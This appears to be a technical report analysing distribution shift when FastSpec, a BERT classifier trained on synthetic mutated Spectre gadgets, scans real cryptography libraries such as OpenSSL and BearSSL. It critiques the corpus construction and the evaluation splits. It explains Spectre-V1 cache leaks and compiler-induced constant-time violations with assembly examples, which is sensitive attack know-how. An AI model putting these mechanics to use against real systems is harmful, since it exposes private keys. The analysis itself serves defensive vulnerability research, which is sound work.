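# Covariate shift when a classifier trained on synthetic assembly code is applied to real cryptography libraries

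## The detector, the code it reads and the kinds of distribution shift

A vulnerability detector is a program that reads other programs and marks the places an attacker could exploit. Some detectors apply hand-written rules. Others are classifiers, statistical models that learn from code labelled vulnerable or safe and then predict the label of new code. Training a classifier requires many labelled examples. Real examples are scarce for some of the flaws that threaten cryptography libraries (the collections of routines that other software calls to encrypt, sign and verify), so researchers have turned to programs that generate synthetic ones.

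Generated code doesn't look like the code in a real library. Covariate shift is one form of this mismatch, in which the inputs come from a different distribution but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *FastSpec* (Tol, Gulmezoglu and colleagues, 2020) is the case closest to this report's subject. It trained a classifier on generated examples of one flaw, the Spectre-V1 gadget, and then ran it on OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library.

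### From bytes to an alarm

A processor runs machine code, which is a string of bytes. Assembly is the same code written as readable text, with one line per instruction. Pornin (2025), in *Constant-Time Code*, gives an example from the Apple II's processor. The bytes A9 2A correspond to the line `LDA #$2A`, which loads the number 2A (hexadecimal for 42) into register A. A register is one of the few storage slots inside the processor.

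Libraries usually reach their users as binaries, and a disassembler turns the bytes back into assembly. On x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers, instructions vary in length and no byte marks where one ends. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) prints the nine bytes 13 BC 13 BD 13 BE 13 12 17, which decode into an addition of seven bytes and another of two. If decoding starts one byte late, the first instruction becomes a load of a constant into the stack pointer. Even correct disassembly lacks the programmer's comments and types, and it doesn't record which values are secret.

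Tol and colleagues split assembly code into tokens for the classifier. The line `movq (%rax), %rdx` becomes six tokens: the instruction name, two parentheses, a comma and two registers. To keep the vocabulary small, they replace every constant with one placeholder and every jump label with another, which leaves 960 distinct tokens. The classifier processes a fixed-length window of tokens at a time, sliding the window along until it has covered the whole function.

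The detector reads OpenSSL in windows of 80 tokens. Its training data held 370 million tokens in 107 million lines, or about three and a half tokens a line, so a window spans very roughly 23 lines of assembly. Kocher and colleagues could put up to 188 simple instructions between the two halves of a Spectre gadget on one laptop processor and still leak data, so a gadget can easily be longer than the window.

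Inside the classifier, each token becomes a vector of numbers, several layers mix these vectors so that each reflects its neighbours, and a last layer boils the window down to two numbers, a_0 for "safe" and a_1 for "vulnerable". The softmax function turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = exp(a_1) / (exp(a_0) + exp(a_1))

The detector raises an alarm if the score s(x) is at least a threshold t. Tol and colleagues use t = 0.48 and give each function the highest score among its windows, so one window that reaches the threshold is enough to flag a function of any length. The score can reasonably be read as an estimate of the probability that a window is vulnerable, but only for the kind of code in the training set. The formula does not adjust the score for other kinds of code.

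### A Spectre-V1 gadget

Reading a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. Instead of waiting, a modern processor predicts which way the next branch will go and executes ahead on that path. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and restores its registers. This is called speculative execution. Kocher and colleagues showed that the discarded work can be harmful, contrary to what designers had long assumed, because the cache (a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data) still holds whatever the discarded instructions loaded.

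The standard example below is simplified from a listing in *Spectre Mitigations in Microsoft's C/C++ Compiler* (Kocher, 2018). The caller supplies an index x in register `rcx`.

```
      mov   eax, [array1_size]      ; fetch the length of array1
      cmp   rcx, rax                ; compare x with it
      jae   done                    ; x too large: skip the rest
      movzx eax, byte [array1+rcx]  ; read array1[x]
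      shl   rax, 9                  ; multiply that byte by 512
      movzx eax, byte [array2+rax]  ; read array2 at the resulting offset
      and   [temp], al
done: ret
```

This code is correct when its instructions run in order. The first three lines are a bounds check that rejects any x past the end of `array1`.

The attacker first calls the function repeatedly with valid indexes, which trains the branch predictor to expect that the check will pass. Next the attacker makes sure that `array1_size` and `array2` are not in the cache, and calls the function again with an x that points far outside `array1`, at a byte of a secret key. While the comparison waits for `array1_size`, the processor follows the predicted path and reads the key byte. If the byte is 75, the shift turns it into 38,400, and the processor requests `array2` at offset 38,400. When `array1_size` arrives, the processor detects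 the misprediction and restores the registers to their old values, but the piece of `array2` at offset 38,400 stays in the cache.

To recover the byte, the attacker times a read at each of the 256 offsets 0, 512, 1024 and so on. The read at 75 × 512 is fast and the others are slow. The multiplication is there because caches work in lines of typically 64 or 128 bytes, and spacing the offsets 512 apart gives every possible byte value a line of its own. (An attacker who cannot read `array2` directly has other, more roundabout ways to find out which line changed.)

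Vulnerable code can differ from safe code by a single instruction. The x86 instruction `lfence` stops speculation, and Microsoft's compiler inserted one after the `jae` in the first of Kocher's 15 test functions. In the thirteenth, where the bounds check is in a small helper function, the compiler produced the same instructions without the `lfence`, so the two listings have opposite labels.

### A constant-time violation

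Code can also leak secrets through timing without speculative execution. The standard defence is constant-time code, whose running time may vary as long as the variation reveals no secret. In practice, according to *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024), this means that branches, memory operations and the operands of variable-latency instructions must not depend on a secret. Integer division is the usual variable-latency instruction that causes leaks. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) cites exploitable flaws in Kyber and HQC, two encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers, that arose when a compiler chose non-constant-time instructions for division by a constant.

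Pornin's example is a branch. Some public-key operations raise a number g to a secret power by working through the exponent bit by bit. At each step the running value r becomes r² if the bit is 0 and g·r² if the bit is 1. A careful programmer computes both and then selects the right one with bit masks, so that the same instructions run either way. Pornin fed a selection routine of this kind, derived from the BearSSL library, to the Clang 18.1.3 compiler. Slightly simplified, the output was this:

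```
      test  rdx, rdx    ; is the array length zero?  (public)
      je    done
      test  ecx, ecx    ; is the selection bit zero? (secret)
      je    done
      shl   rdx, 3      ; convert words to bytes
      jmp   memcpy      ; copy the second array over the first
done: ret
```

The compiler optimized the masks into faster code that performs the copy only when the secret bit is 1. An attacker who can observe whether the copy happened learns one bit of the private exponent per step. A reviewer reading only the source code would have passed the original routine, which is a good reason to scan assembly.

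The two flaws are closely related. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) defines a speculative leak using the same hypothetical observer as the constant-time literature, one who sees the addresses of memory accesses and the targets of jumps. A program leaks speculatively if speculative execution lets this observer distinguish two starting states that are indistinguishable under ordinary execution. Code can therefore follow the constant-time rules and still leak, as the gadget above does if `x` and the contents of `array1` are public.

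Anyone who obtains a private key can decrypt or sign as its owner. Pornin notes that timing attacks work remotely, for instance between two virtual machines on the same host in a data centre. Kocher points out that one Spectre gadget anywhere in a process's address space is enough for an attack, even if it is in code unrelated to security.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Let x be a window and y its label, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. The training examples come from a source distribution p_S(x, y), here the synthetic corpus. The detector goes to work on a target distribution p_T(x, y), here the real libraries. Textbook machine learning assumes that these are the same. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, use "dataset shift" for every case in which they differ, and the useful question is which part of the distribution has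 moved. One can split it in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

**Covariate shift** means that p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x) while p_S(y | x) = p_T(y | x). Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of that book, traces the term to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. For an assembly example, take two lines from the addition of very large numbers, where each step passes a carry to the next:

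```
adc  rax, [rsi+8]
adc  rdx, [rsi+16]
```

Suppose windows full of such lines make up a tenth of a cryptography library but almost none of the synthetic corpus. These windows are safe in both, and only their frequency differs.

Storkey argues that a change in p(x) can do harm only if the model of p(y | x) is wrong somewhere. If the model is correct, the change makes no difference, because the prediction for a given x doesn't depend on how common x is. He gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data, which can fit well where the training points lie and poorly where the test points lie. A neural network is far more flexible than a straight line, but it has a similar weakness, since training does little to make it score carry chains correctly if the training data contains hardly any.

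**Label shift** (Storkey calls it prior probability shift) means that p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y) while p_S(x | y) = p_T(x | y). The share of vulnerable windows changes, and the code within each class looks as it did before. Take a window that catches only the tail of the gadget:

```
movzx eax, byte [array1+rcx]
shl   rax, 9
movzx eax, byte [array2+rax]
```

This could be the end of a leak or a harmless table lookup. Suppose it appears in 19% of vulnerable windows and 1% of safe ones. In a training set that is half vulnerable, the chance that such a window is vulnerable is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.01), or 95%. In a library where 1% of windows are vulnerable, Bayes' rule gives 0.0019 / (0.0019 + 0.0099), or about 16%. Synthetic training sets tend to have this problem because the people who build them choose how many vulnerable examples to include.

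That example was not a covariate shift, because p(y | x) changed. The two definitions overlap only if the window fully determines its label, in which case a change in the share of vulnerable windows is a change in p(x).

**Concept shift** means that p(y | x) itself differs: the same window has a different chance of being vulnerable in source and target. Pornin's listing already contains the example. It has two `test` and `je` pairs, one on a public length and one on a secret bit, and they differ only in the register. Now imagine a generator that always puts the secret in `ecx`, and a library routine that happens to keep a length there:

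```
test  ecx, ecx
je    done
```

These lines are a violation in the synthetic corpus but fine in the library routine. The window does not show which case applies, because the difference lies in what the caller put into `ecx`. *FSLH* (2025) states explicitly that in constant-time programming the programmer must first identify every input as public or secret. Spectre gadgets also depend on context. Kocher's functions are dangerous in programs where an adversary controls `x`, and he says that a compiler working on one function often cannot know whether an adversary does.

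Covariate shift requires the same input x to be equally likely to be vulnerable in both datasets, which is a stronger assumption for assembly than it first appears. Whether code leaks depends on the code, its callers and the processor, and moving the code to another dataset does not change that. But x includes only what the classifier reads. For example, just before a read from a 16-byte array, `and ecx, 15` keeps the index in range even during speculation, while `and ecx, 65535` does not. Once a single placeholder replaces every constant, the two instructions are identical, and the chance that a window containing one is vulnerable depends on how often each mask occurs in the dataset. If the source and target differ in that frequency, a covariate shift in the full code becomes a concept shift in the tokens. Shorter windows and coarser tokens both make this more likely.

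### Measuring how well a detector does

Four measures recur in this literature. They apply to windows or to whole functions, depending on what the tester counts.

- Recall is the share of vulnerable examples that raise an alarm.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe examples that raise an alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that point to vulnerable examples.
- AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, equals the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable example scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (with a tie counting as half).

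Recall is computed only from vulnerable code and the false-positive rate only from non-vulnerable code, so a pure label shift changes neither at a fixed threshold. It doesn't change AUC either. Precision depends on both classes, so it falls as vulnerable code gets rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. Covariate shift or concept shift can change all four metrics.

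## Building a synthetic assembly corpus, and what the classifier learns from it

For FastSpec's training set, Tol and colleagues generated Spectre gadgets from a few hand-written functions and took non-gadgets from existing Linux libraries. The classifier can therefore get the labels right either by recognizing gadgets or by distinguishing generated code from library code, and only the first is useful on OpenSSL.

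### From 17 functions to a million gadgets

Tol and colleagues started with 17 hand-written seed programs, from which they generated the rest of the gadgets: Kocher's 15 C functions and two modified examples from Spectector, an earlier detection tool. They compiled each seed with GCC, Clang and Intel's icc, once without optimization (`-O0`) and once with the usual optimizations (`-O2`). This produced six assembly functions per seed, or 102 in total.

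A mutation program then pads these functions with junk. For a function of L instructions it inserts n random instructions at random positions, with n running from 1 to L, and it makes a fixed number of mutants for each n. It picks from 95 instruction names and 96 registers. At n = L, half of the mutant is padding. Here is one padded gadget from the paper, converted to the notation used above:

```
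      mov    eax, [size]
      cmp    rax, rdi
      jbe    done
      lea    rax, [array1]
      movzx  eax, byte [rdi+rax]
      ror    rsi, 1              ; padding
      shl    rax, 9
      lea    rcx, [array2]
      movss  xmm4, xmm8          ; padding
      mov    al, [rax+rcx]
      and    [temp], al
      movd   r14d, xmm1          ; padding
      test   rcx, r15            ; padding
      sbb    r9d, r13d           ; padding
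done: ret
      cmovl  r10d, r8d           ; padding
```

None of the six marked instructions contributes to the leak. The last one can't run in normal execution because it comes after the `ret` and nothing jumps to it.

The padding makes sense because gadgets in real software can have up to 150 instructions between the branch and the speculative memory access, according to a finding that Tol and colleagues cite. They expect a classifier trained only on Kocher's compact functions to do badly on large programs.

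Random padding also destroys most gadgets. An inserted instruction can overwrite the index or change the flags that the conditional jump reads, and an inserted `lfence` can stop the speculation. Tol and colleagues therefore attacked each mutant twice. In the first attack they supplied only out-of-bounds indexes, so the branch predictor never learned to expect a valid one. If the secret leaked anyway, the bounds check itself was broken, and they discarded the mutant. The second was the full Spectre attack, which they read out with Flush+Reload, a form of the cache timing described earlier. They discarded mutants that leaked nothing in this attack. The seeds leak in different ways (for example, the fourth shifts the index by one bit), so the team wrote 16 versions of the attack code.

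Only 5% of the compiled mutants passed, which left almost 1.1 million gadgets. Tol and colleagues must therefore have discarded about 21 million mutants.

The positive labels are unusually reliable, since every surviving gadget leaked a secret on a real processor. But the selection is biased, as Tol and colleagues acknowledge. Their attack code only recovers secrets that leak the way the original seed did, with the secret byte multiplied by 512 or 4096. If a mutation creates a new kind of leak, the attack will probably fail and the mutant will be discarded. The corpus therefore varies far more in its padding than in how its gadgets leak.

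### SpectreGAN

A 5% success rate is wasteful, so Tol and colleagues also trained a neural network, SpectreGAN, to write gadgets. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two networks train against each other. A generator produces examples, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. SpectreGAN adapts MaskGAN, a GAN for text. It hides some of the tokens in an existing gadget, and the generator fills the gaps using the surrounding code. The "real" examples are the mutants, so SpectreGAN learns to imitate the mutation program's output.

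The generator draws each missing token at random from its predicted probabilities. This adds variety, but it also blocks ordinary training, because a gradient can't pass through a random draw. SpectreGAN gets around this with rewards. For each filled-in token x_t, the discriminator estimates the probability that it is the original one, and the logarithm of that probability is the reward. The generator's weights then move in the direction

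(R_t − b_t) ∇ log G(x_t)

where G(x_t) is the probability that the generator gave to the token, R_t adds up the rewards from position t onward (with a discount factor of 0.89 for later ones), and b_t is a baseline that a third network supplies. Tokens that beat the baseline become more likely.

SpectreGAN's networks are two-layer LSTMs, which read a sequence one token at a time and handle up to 250 tokens from a vocabulary of 419. Training the generator to restore hidden tokens took about 50 hours on a single graphics card, and the adversarial phase then took another 30. Tol and colleagues tried five masking rates and generated 100,000 gadgets with each. The best rate was 0.3, where up to 72% of the compiled outputs passed the attack tests. They then generated 70,000 gadgets at that rate, which brought the corpus to about 1.2 million gadgets, only about 6% of them from SpectreGAN.

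To show that the gadgets are diverse, the team counted distinct 5-grams (runs of five consecutive tokens) in 5,000 gadgets from each method. The seeds had 4,747 and the generated gadgets had about 1.9 million, some 400 times as many. This is weaker evidence of diversity than it appears, because inserting one four-token instruction creates up to eight new 5-grams, one for each run that overlaps it, without changing the leak.

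Two older detectors that don't use machine learning give a better indication. oo7, which tracks attacker-controlled data through a program using hand-written rules that cover Kocher's examples, still caught 94% of a sample of 100,000 gadgets. Spectector, which explores a program's possible paths with symbolic inputs, missed only 1% of the gadgets it could process. So most of the corpus is still recognizably Kocher's examples with padding added. The exceptions are useful, though. oo7 missed gadgets in which a conditional move (`cmov`) or an exchange (`xchg`) handles the attacker's index, and Tol and colleagues traced these misses to real bugs in how it tracks data.

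### Training the classifier

FastSpec's classifier is a small version of BERT, a language model Google researchers designed for ordinary text. It has three layers with two attention heads each and represents every token as 64 numbers.

Pre-training uses two tasks, neither of which needs labels. In the first, the model predicts 15% of the tokens. Of these, 80% are replaced with a mask token, 10% with a random token, and 10% are left unchanged. In the second, the model predicts whether one piece of code directly followed another, with each piece up to 50 tokens long. Pre-training took about six hours, plus another hour to extend the model to sequences of 250 tokens.

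Fine-tuning introduces the labels, 1 for gadgets and 0 for everything else, and needed only twenty minutes of training. Tol and colleagues put a special token at the front of each sequence, and the softmax layer takes only the vector at that position as input.

They held out 20% of the data for testing and report 1.3 million true positives, 110 false positives and 55 false negatives. The number of true positives is odd, since 20% of 1.2 million gadgets is only 240,000. Perhaps they counted something smaller than whole gadgets, or tested on more than the held-out data. Either way, the classifier made very few errors, which means either that it works very well or that the test was too easy.

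### Detecting leaks or detecting generated code

The test may well have been too easy, because the non-gadgets come from disassembled Linux libraries. Tol and colleagues assume that these libraries contain so few gadgets that the mislabelled ones act as harmless noise. Their conference slides show the two halves of the corpus as separate pipelines. In one, they compile, mutate and test C examples, and in the other, they disassemble Linux binaries.

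So every positive example is generated and every negative example is real. Statisticians say that label and origin are confounded. Writing o for the origin of a window x, the training data satisfy

p_S(y = 1 | x) = p_S(o = generated | x)

The rules "raise an alarm if the code leaks" and "raise an alarm if the code looks generated" give the same answers on almost all of this data. Where they differ, the second rule fits the labels better, because any real gadget in a Linux library is labeled 0. Testing on a held-out fifth of the same corpus can't distinguish the two rules. A library scan can, because all the code in a library is real and a detector following the second rule would never raise an alarm.

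The second rule may also be the easier one to learn. Compilers don't leave an unreachable `cmovl` after a `ret`, or copy one floating-point register to another in the middle of a table lookup for no reason. The insertion list also has `sbb` (subtract with borrow) but lacks `adc` (add with carry). Kocher's functions don't do big-number arithmetic, so `adc` will appear almost exclusively in safe examples. Instruction spelling may differ too. GCC writes a 32-bit load into a register as `movl`, while the disassembler objdump usually writes `mov`, because the register already shows the size. If the gadgets went into training as compiler output and the libraries as disassembly, the extra letter would be a strong clue.

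In a small experiment, *Static and Microarchitectural ML-Based Approaches For Detecting Spectre Vulnerabilities and Attacks* (Biringa, Baye and Kul, 2022) found that simple classifiers were enough for this task. The researchers combined FastSpec gadgets with disassembled Linux libraries, about 5,000 examples in all, and shuffled them into an 80/20 split. After removing directory paths and file-format strings, they trained five standard classifiers. They report F1, which combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1. On the test set, logistic regression, a very simple classifier, scored 0.999, and a random forest scored 1.000. One would expect such scores if the classifiers could infer the label from the code's origin, but the scores don't prove this, since the leak pattern itself might also be easy to spot.

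However, FastSpec reached an AUC of 0.998 on OpenSSL functions, where both classes are real code. A classifier that only detected generated code could not do that. A classifier can use both rules at once, though, and the OpenSSL result doesn't show how much each contributes.

Generated code that doesn't leak would answer this more directly. Changing the last load in the padded gadget above from `[rax+rcx]` to `[rdx+rcx]` removes the leak, because the address no longer depends on the secret byte, but it leaves the padding intact and changes only one token. The detector could then be tested on a few thousand of these pairs. If it flags 99% of the gadgets and 97% of the harmless versions, it has learned to recognize the generator, but if it flags only 3% of the harmless versions, it is responding to the leak. It would be better to make the gadgets safe in several ways, because with `lfence`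 alone a detector could pass by learning that `lfence` means safe.

A cruder test is to delete the bounds check and both array reads, then score the remaining padding. If the score stays above the alarm threshold, the leak wasn't needed to trigger the alarm. Inserting gadgets into real programs would test whether the classifier still detects them without the synthetic padding.

The 21 million rejected mutants could serve as generated negatives, both for this test and for retraining, but they would need sorting first. Mutants that failed the first attack have a broken bounds check and leak without any speculation, so they aren't safe. Some of those that failed the second may leak in a way the attack code didn't test for.

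### Corpora compiled from artificial source code

Three other studies draw both classes from the same kind of artificial program, so a classifier can't infer the label from a program's origin. They cover ordinary bugs such as buffer overflows, not Spectre gadgets or constant-time violations.

Two studies use the Juliet test suite from NIST, the US standards institute, a set of tens of thousands of small C and C++ programs with flawed functions and corrected counterparts. *ROMEO* (Brust, Sonnekalb and Gruner, 2021) compiled the suite with GCC, disassembled the result and trained a transformer on the assembly text. *SEMA-GUARD* (Dursunoglu and Sulkalar, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, turned each assembly function into a control-flow graph, added hints about stack use, memory access and the spread of input data, and trained a graph neural network.

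The third paper, *Deep Learning-based Binary Analysis for Vulnerability Detection in x86-64 Machine Code* (Petingola, 2026), uses encoded instructions instead of assembly text and leaves out constants and address offsets. The programs come from FormAI-v2, a collection of 331,000 C programs written by nine large language models and labelled by a model checker, a tool that searches execution paths for violations.

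| Study | Corpus | Split | Accuracy | Test on real binaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brust and colleagues | Juliet as x86-64 assembly, about 168,000 functions | random, 80/10/10 | 96.9% | none |
| Dursunoglu and Sulkalar | Juliet as assembly, 19,376 functions in the test part | 75/25, same class shares in both parts | 85.1% | none |
| Petingola | LLM-written C as x86-64 machine code, 150,408 binaries per flaw type | by source file, 80/10/10 | 93.2% (null pointers), 86.6% (array bounds), 83.9% (integer overflows) | none |

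As a baseline for these accuracies, a program that labels everything safe would score about 74% on Brust and colleagues' data and 70% on Dursunoglu and Sulkalar's. It would score 50% on Petingola's balanced sets.

SEMA-GUARD found 3,386 vulnerable functions and missed 2,407, a recall of 58%, according to Dursunoglu and Sulkalar's confusion matrix. They report a recall of 0.774, which matches the average of 58% for vulnerable functions and 96% for safe ones. The 58% is the relevant figure for a user who wants to know how many flaws the tool will find.

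Giveaways can remain even when both classes come from Juliet. Its function names contain the words "good" and "bad", so Brust and colleagues replaced local names with random codes. They also removed one standard type of safe function and kept flawed functions out of the context of safe ones. To check for remaining giveaways, they used a Juliet category that consists of suspicious comments. Compilation deletes comments, so nothing in the assembly should reveal the label. Their model scored 77.4% on this category, while always answering "safe" scores 80.6%. This is reassuring, but the category has only 31 test examples, so the two scores differ by one correct answer. The check also can't detect a giveaway that occurs only in other categories.

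Brust and colleagues also measured how much the model gains when its input includes the functions that the examined function calls. Without them, overall accuracy dropped from 96.9% to 90.2%. In cases where the flaw depends on data that one function returns to another in the same file, accuracy dropped from 98.6% to 65.7%. A classifier that reads one short window at a time, as FastSpec does, can't detect such connections either.

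### A million variants of 15 seeds

A detection rate measured on the FastSpec corpus is less precise than the corpus's size suggests. Two mutants of the same seed share the bounds check and the array reads, in the same order. If the detector catches one, it will probably catch the other, so the second adds little information about how often it catches gadgets in general.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this situation. If N examples fall into groups of m, and two members of the same group have correlation ρ in whether the detector catches them, the effective number of independent examples is

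N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the two modified Spectector examples are counted with the originals, there are 15 groups. If these are equally large, 1.1 million mutants make m about 73,000. Nobody has measured ρ here, but even a value of 0.1 brings the effective number down to 150. With ρ = 0.5 it is 30, and with ρ = 1 it is 15. Generating another million mutants would not noticeably change these figures, because the formula approaches 15/ρ for large groups. The extra mutants can still teach the classifier to ignore padding, but neither the classifier nor its testers can learn much from them about kinds of gadget outside the 15 groups.

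The usual random split hides the problem. Tol and colleagues set aside 20% of their data for testing and describe no grouping by seed. If they drew that 20% at random, each seed would have roughly 59,000 mutants in the training set and 15,000 in the test set. The chance that all m mutants of a seed land in the same set is 0.8^m + 0.2^m, which is about 1% for 20 mutants and effectively zero for 73,000. Every test gadget would therefore have thousands of mutants of the same seed in the training data, many from the same compiler at the same optimization level.

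Petingola avoided the same problem. To get enough examples of array-bound errors, he compiled 25,068 source files six times each with different optimization settings, but he divided the files into training and test sets before compiling them, so versions of one program never appear in both sets. Brust and colleagues considered splitting Juliet by functional variant (the particular flawed operation, which recurs in many test cases) but decided against it because earlier studies had split at random and they wanted comparable scores. Their choice is understandable, but their 96.9% partly reflects how well the model recognizes templates it has already seen.

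For FastSpec, the equivalent would be to leave out one seed at a time, training on the descendants of the other 14 and testing on the descendants of the one left out, until every seed has been tested. Each seed's six compiled versions and any modified copies would have to be held out together. SpectreGAN learned from mutants of every seed, so its existing gadgets can't be used either. Dropping them, 6% of the corpus, would be easier than retraining SpectreGAN for each round, which would take about 1,200 hours. The pre-training data must also exclude the held-out seed. Repeating BERT's training 15 times would take around 110 hours at the speeds Tol and colleagues report, less than five days on one graphics card. The negative examples would naturally be split by library, with all functions from one library in the same part.

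These 15 tests would be harder and more informative than the random split. Their results should also be reported separately, because an average can hide a seed that the detector misses completely. The detector is most likely to perform poorly on Kocher's examples 10 to 15, where Tol and colleagues note more complex ways of encoding the secret.

Fifteen seeds still give only a rough estimate of recall. If the detector caught 12 of the 15 held-out seeds, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on new seeds would run from about 55% to 93%. That interval is valid only if the seeds are a random sample of gadgets, but Kocher wrote them by hand to probe a single compiler's defences. Nobody knows how closely they resemble the gadgets that arise by accident in a library.

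## How the assembly of real cryptography libraries differs

Much of OpenSSL's fastest code never went through a compiler, and the compiled parts of cryptography libraries contain tricks that ordinary C programs have no use for. A corpus grown from short C functions has little of either. (FastSpec's safe examples do come from real libraries, but its gadgets don't.)

### Hand-written and script-generated assembly

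OpenSSL's developers write many speed-critical routines as Perl scripts that print assembly. Flutter's *Perl scripts for assembler sources*, a copy of the README from OpenSSL's source tree, lists five output formats that one script can produce. The formats can differ in which registers hold a function's arguments, as well as in syntax. In Android's *x86 64cpuid*, an older copy of an OpenSSL script, the first four arguments arrive in `rcx`, `rdx`, `r8` and `r9` on Windows but in `rdi`, `rsi`, `rdx` and `rcx` on Unix.

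People also order instructions in ways a compiler rarely would. Flutter's *rc4 md5 x86 64* (2011), again a copy of an OpenSSL script, interleaves the RC4 cipher with the MD5 hash function, because either algorithm alone leaves part of the processor idle. Unrelated MD5 instructions separate the RC4 instructions, much as random padding separates the parts of a FastSpec gadget, except that the MD5 instructions do useful work.

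Developers bypass the compiler for security as well as speed. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) describes an encryption scheme for small ARM processors. The scheme splits a sensitive value into two random-looking shares to defend against attacks that measure power consumption rather than timing. GCC rearranged one C routine so that it XORed the two shares, which briefly reassembled the sensitive value. The developers replaced the routine with hand-written assembly.

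BearSSL is mostly portable C, and its protection against timing attacks depends on how its author wrote the source. Its assembly is therefore closer in style to a corpus of compiled code than OpenSSL's is, but it varies with the compiler.

OpenSSL also has C versions of its routines. Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz, in *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, compiled OpenSSL 3.1.1 with the option `no-asm`, which leaves out the assembly, and the resulting AES code read memory at addresses that depended on the key. They found the option in several projects, including the nginx web server and the Monero cryptocurrency wallet (Monero has since dropped it). OpenSSL's developers consider the option the responsibility of the projects that use it. The code in a copy of OpenSSL 3.1.1 therefore depends on how it was built, and the compiled C version, which has this leak, is the one that most resembles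 a synthetic corpus.

### AES instructions, carry chains and unrolled loops

Modern x86 processors have instructions made for cryptography. `aesenc` performs a whole round of AES, and other instructions speed up the SHA hash functions or process several blocks at once in wide vector registers. Big-number arithmetic has its own set:

```
      mulx  r9, r8, [rsi+8]   ; multiply rdx by one word of the other number
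      adcx  r10, r8           ; add the low half, using one carry flag
      adox  r11, r9           ; add the high half, using another
```

`adcx` and `adox` keep their carries in separate flags, so two additions with carry can proceed side by side. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers, each stored as four 64-bit words, takes 16 groups of three instructions that include this pair. If the programmer unrolls the loop, writing out every group in full, the result is 48 lines with no branches. FastSpec's tokenization turns each group into 17 tokens and the whole multiplication into 272, so an 80-token window covers less than a third of it.

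AES code can run longer still. AES-128 has ten rounds, so a routine that encrypts eight blocks together and writes out every round needs 80 AES instructions at four tokens each. A window inside this code covers two and a half rounds and contains no bounds check and nothing that shows where the key came from.

Padding lengthens Kocher's short seed functions, but it doesn't give them the repetitive structure of unrolled arithmetic.

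### Several versions of the same routine

Not every processor supports every instruction, so OpenSSL includes several versions of its important routines and picks one at run time. At startup, version 3.6.0 checks which features the processor supports and stores the results as individual bits in ten 32-bit vectors (OpenSSL, 2025). The bits cover AES-NI (the AES instructions), AVX2 and AVX-512 (wide vectors), `mulx`, `adcx` and `adox`, the SHA extensions and many others.

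A disassembler finds every version in the binary, but a given machine runs only one of them. If someone checks an alarm by running the code, the flagged version may never execute on the test machine. A tester can force a different path by setting the environment variable `OPENSSL_ia32cap`. Clearing bit 57, for example, switches off AES-NI.

One bit affects security directly because it influences whether OpenSSL applies its slow countermeasures against cache-timing attacks, most notably in the AES assembly. The bit is nominally the processor's flag for hyperthreading, in which two programs share a core, but OpenSSL adjusts it to reflect whether they also share the data cache. The same library file therefore provides different protection on machines where the programs share that cache and machines where they don't.

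### Constant-time idioms and the compilers that undo them

Programmers usually avoid secret-dependent branches with bit masks and conditional moves (`cmov`). BearSSL's masks worked when Pornin wrote the library around 2015, but Clang 18 can turn them into branches, as the earlier example showed. Pornin has a substitute that Clang 18.1.3 doesn't turn into a branch. It reduces the secret condition to two bits and raises the result to the fourth power modulo 5, which gives 0 for 0 and 1 for any other value. A training corpus is unlikely to contain anything like it, and Pornin expects later compilers to turn it into a branch too.

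Three studies have looked for leaks of this kind in real libraries or functions taken from them. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, ran compiled libraries in an emulator with different secret keys and compared the sequences of branches and memory addresses. Gerlach and colleagues combined four existing checking tools. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, compiled the same source with an old and a new version of each compiler and looked for leaks that only one version produced.

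| Study | Code tested | Compilers and settings | Found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schneider and colleagues | 8 libraries, including OpenSSL and BearSSL, on 6 processor architectures | GCC 5 to 13, LLVM 5 to 18, 7 optimization levels | secret-dependent branches in 429 and memory accesses in 368 of 5,716 binaries |
| Gerlach and colleagues | 5 libraries, the 10 finalists of a NIST competition for lightweight ciphers, and small building blocks, on x86 | 7 compilers, several optimization levels | leaks in 1,845 of 12,917 test cases, including code that already leaks in source form |
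| Geimer and Maurice | routines from BearSSL and Mbed TLS, plus known problem cases, on x86-64 | Clang 12 and 18, GCC 9 and 13, `-O3` and `-Os` | new leaks in BearSSL's RSA and ECDSA code with Clang 18, absent with Clang 12 |

Schneider and colleagues' two counts can overlap, so between 7.5% and 14% of their binaries had at least one compiler-induced leak. That is a high rate for software written this carefully. One of the affected libraries, HACL*, has a formal proof that its source code has no such leaks. Leaks were more frequent with newer compilers than with older ones, and more frequent on less common processors such as MIPS and RISC-V than on x86-64.

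They also report 13,341 individual issues, but this figure is much less informative. Two routines, RSA in HACL* and Curve25519 in Botan, account for 88% of the issues, and the same flaw can appear more than a hundred times in one experiment because the compiler copied a small function into many places. Geimer and Maurice avoided this repeated counting by tracing each leaking instruction to its source line and counting those lines.

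OpenSSL isn't among the five libraries with flagged issues, but this is weak evidence about most of its code, because Schneider and colleagues excluded leaks already in the source and routines that use blinding (mixing in random values to hide timing differences). For OpenSSL, this affects AES, RSA and the P-256 elliptic curve, leaving only five of the eleven algorithms.

The results for BearSSL are compatible because they concern different parts of the library. Gerlach and colleagues found evidence supporting its constant-time claims when they tested ciphers, hash functions and text encoding, while the other two studies found leaks in its RSA and elliptic-curve code.

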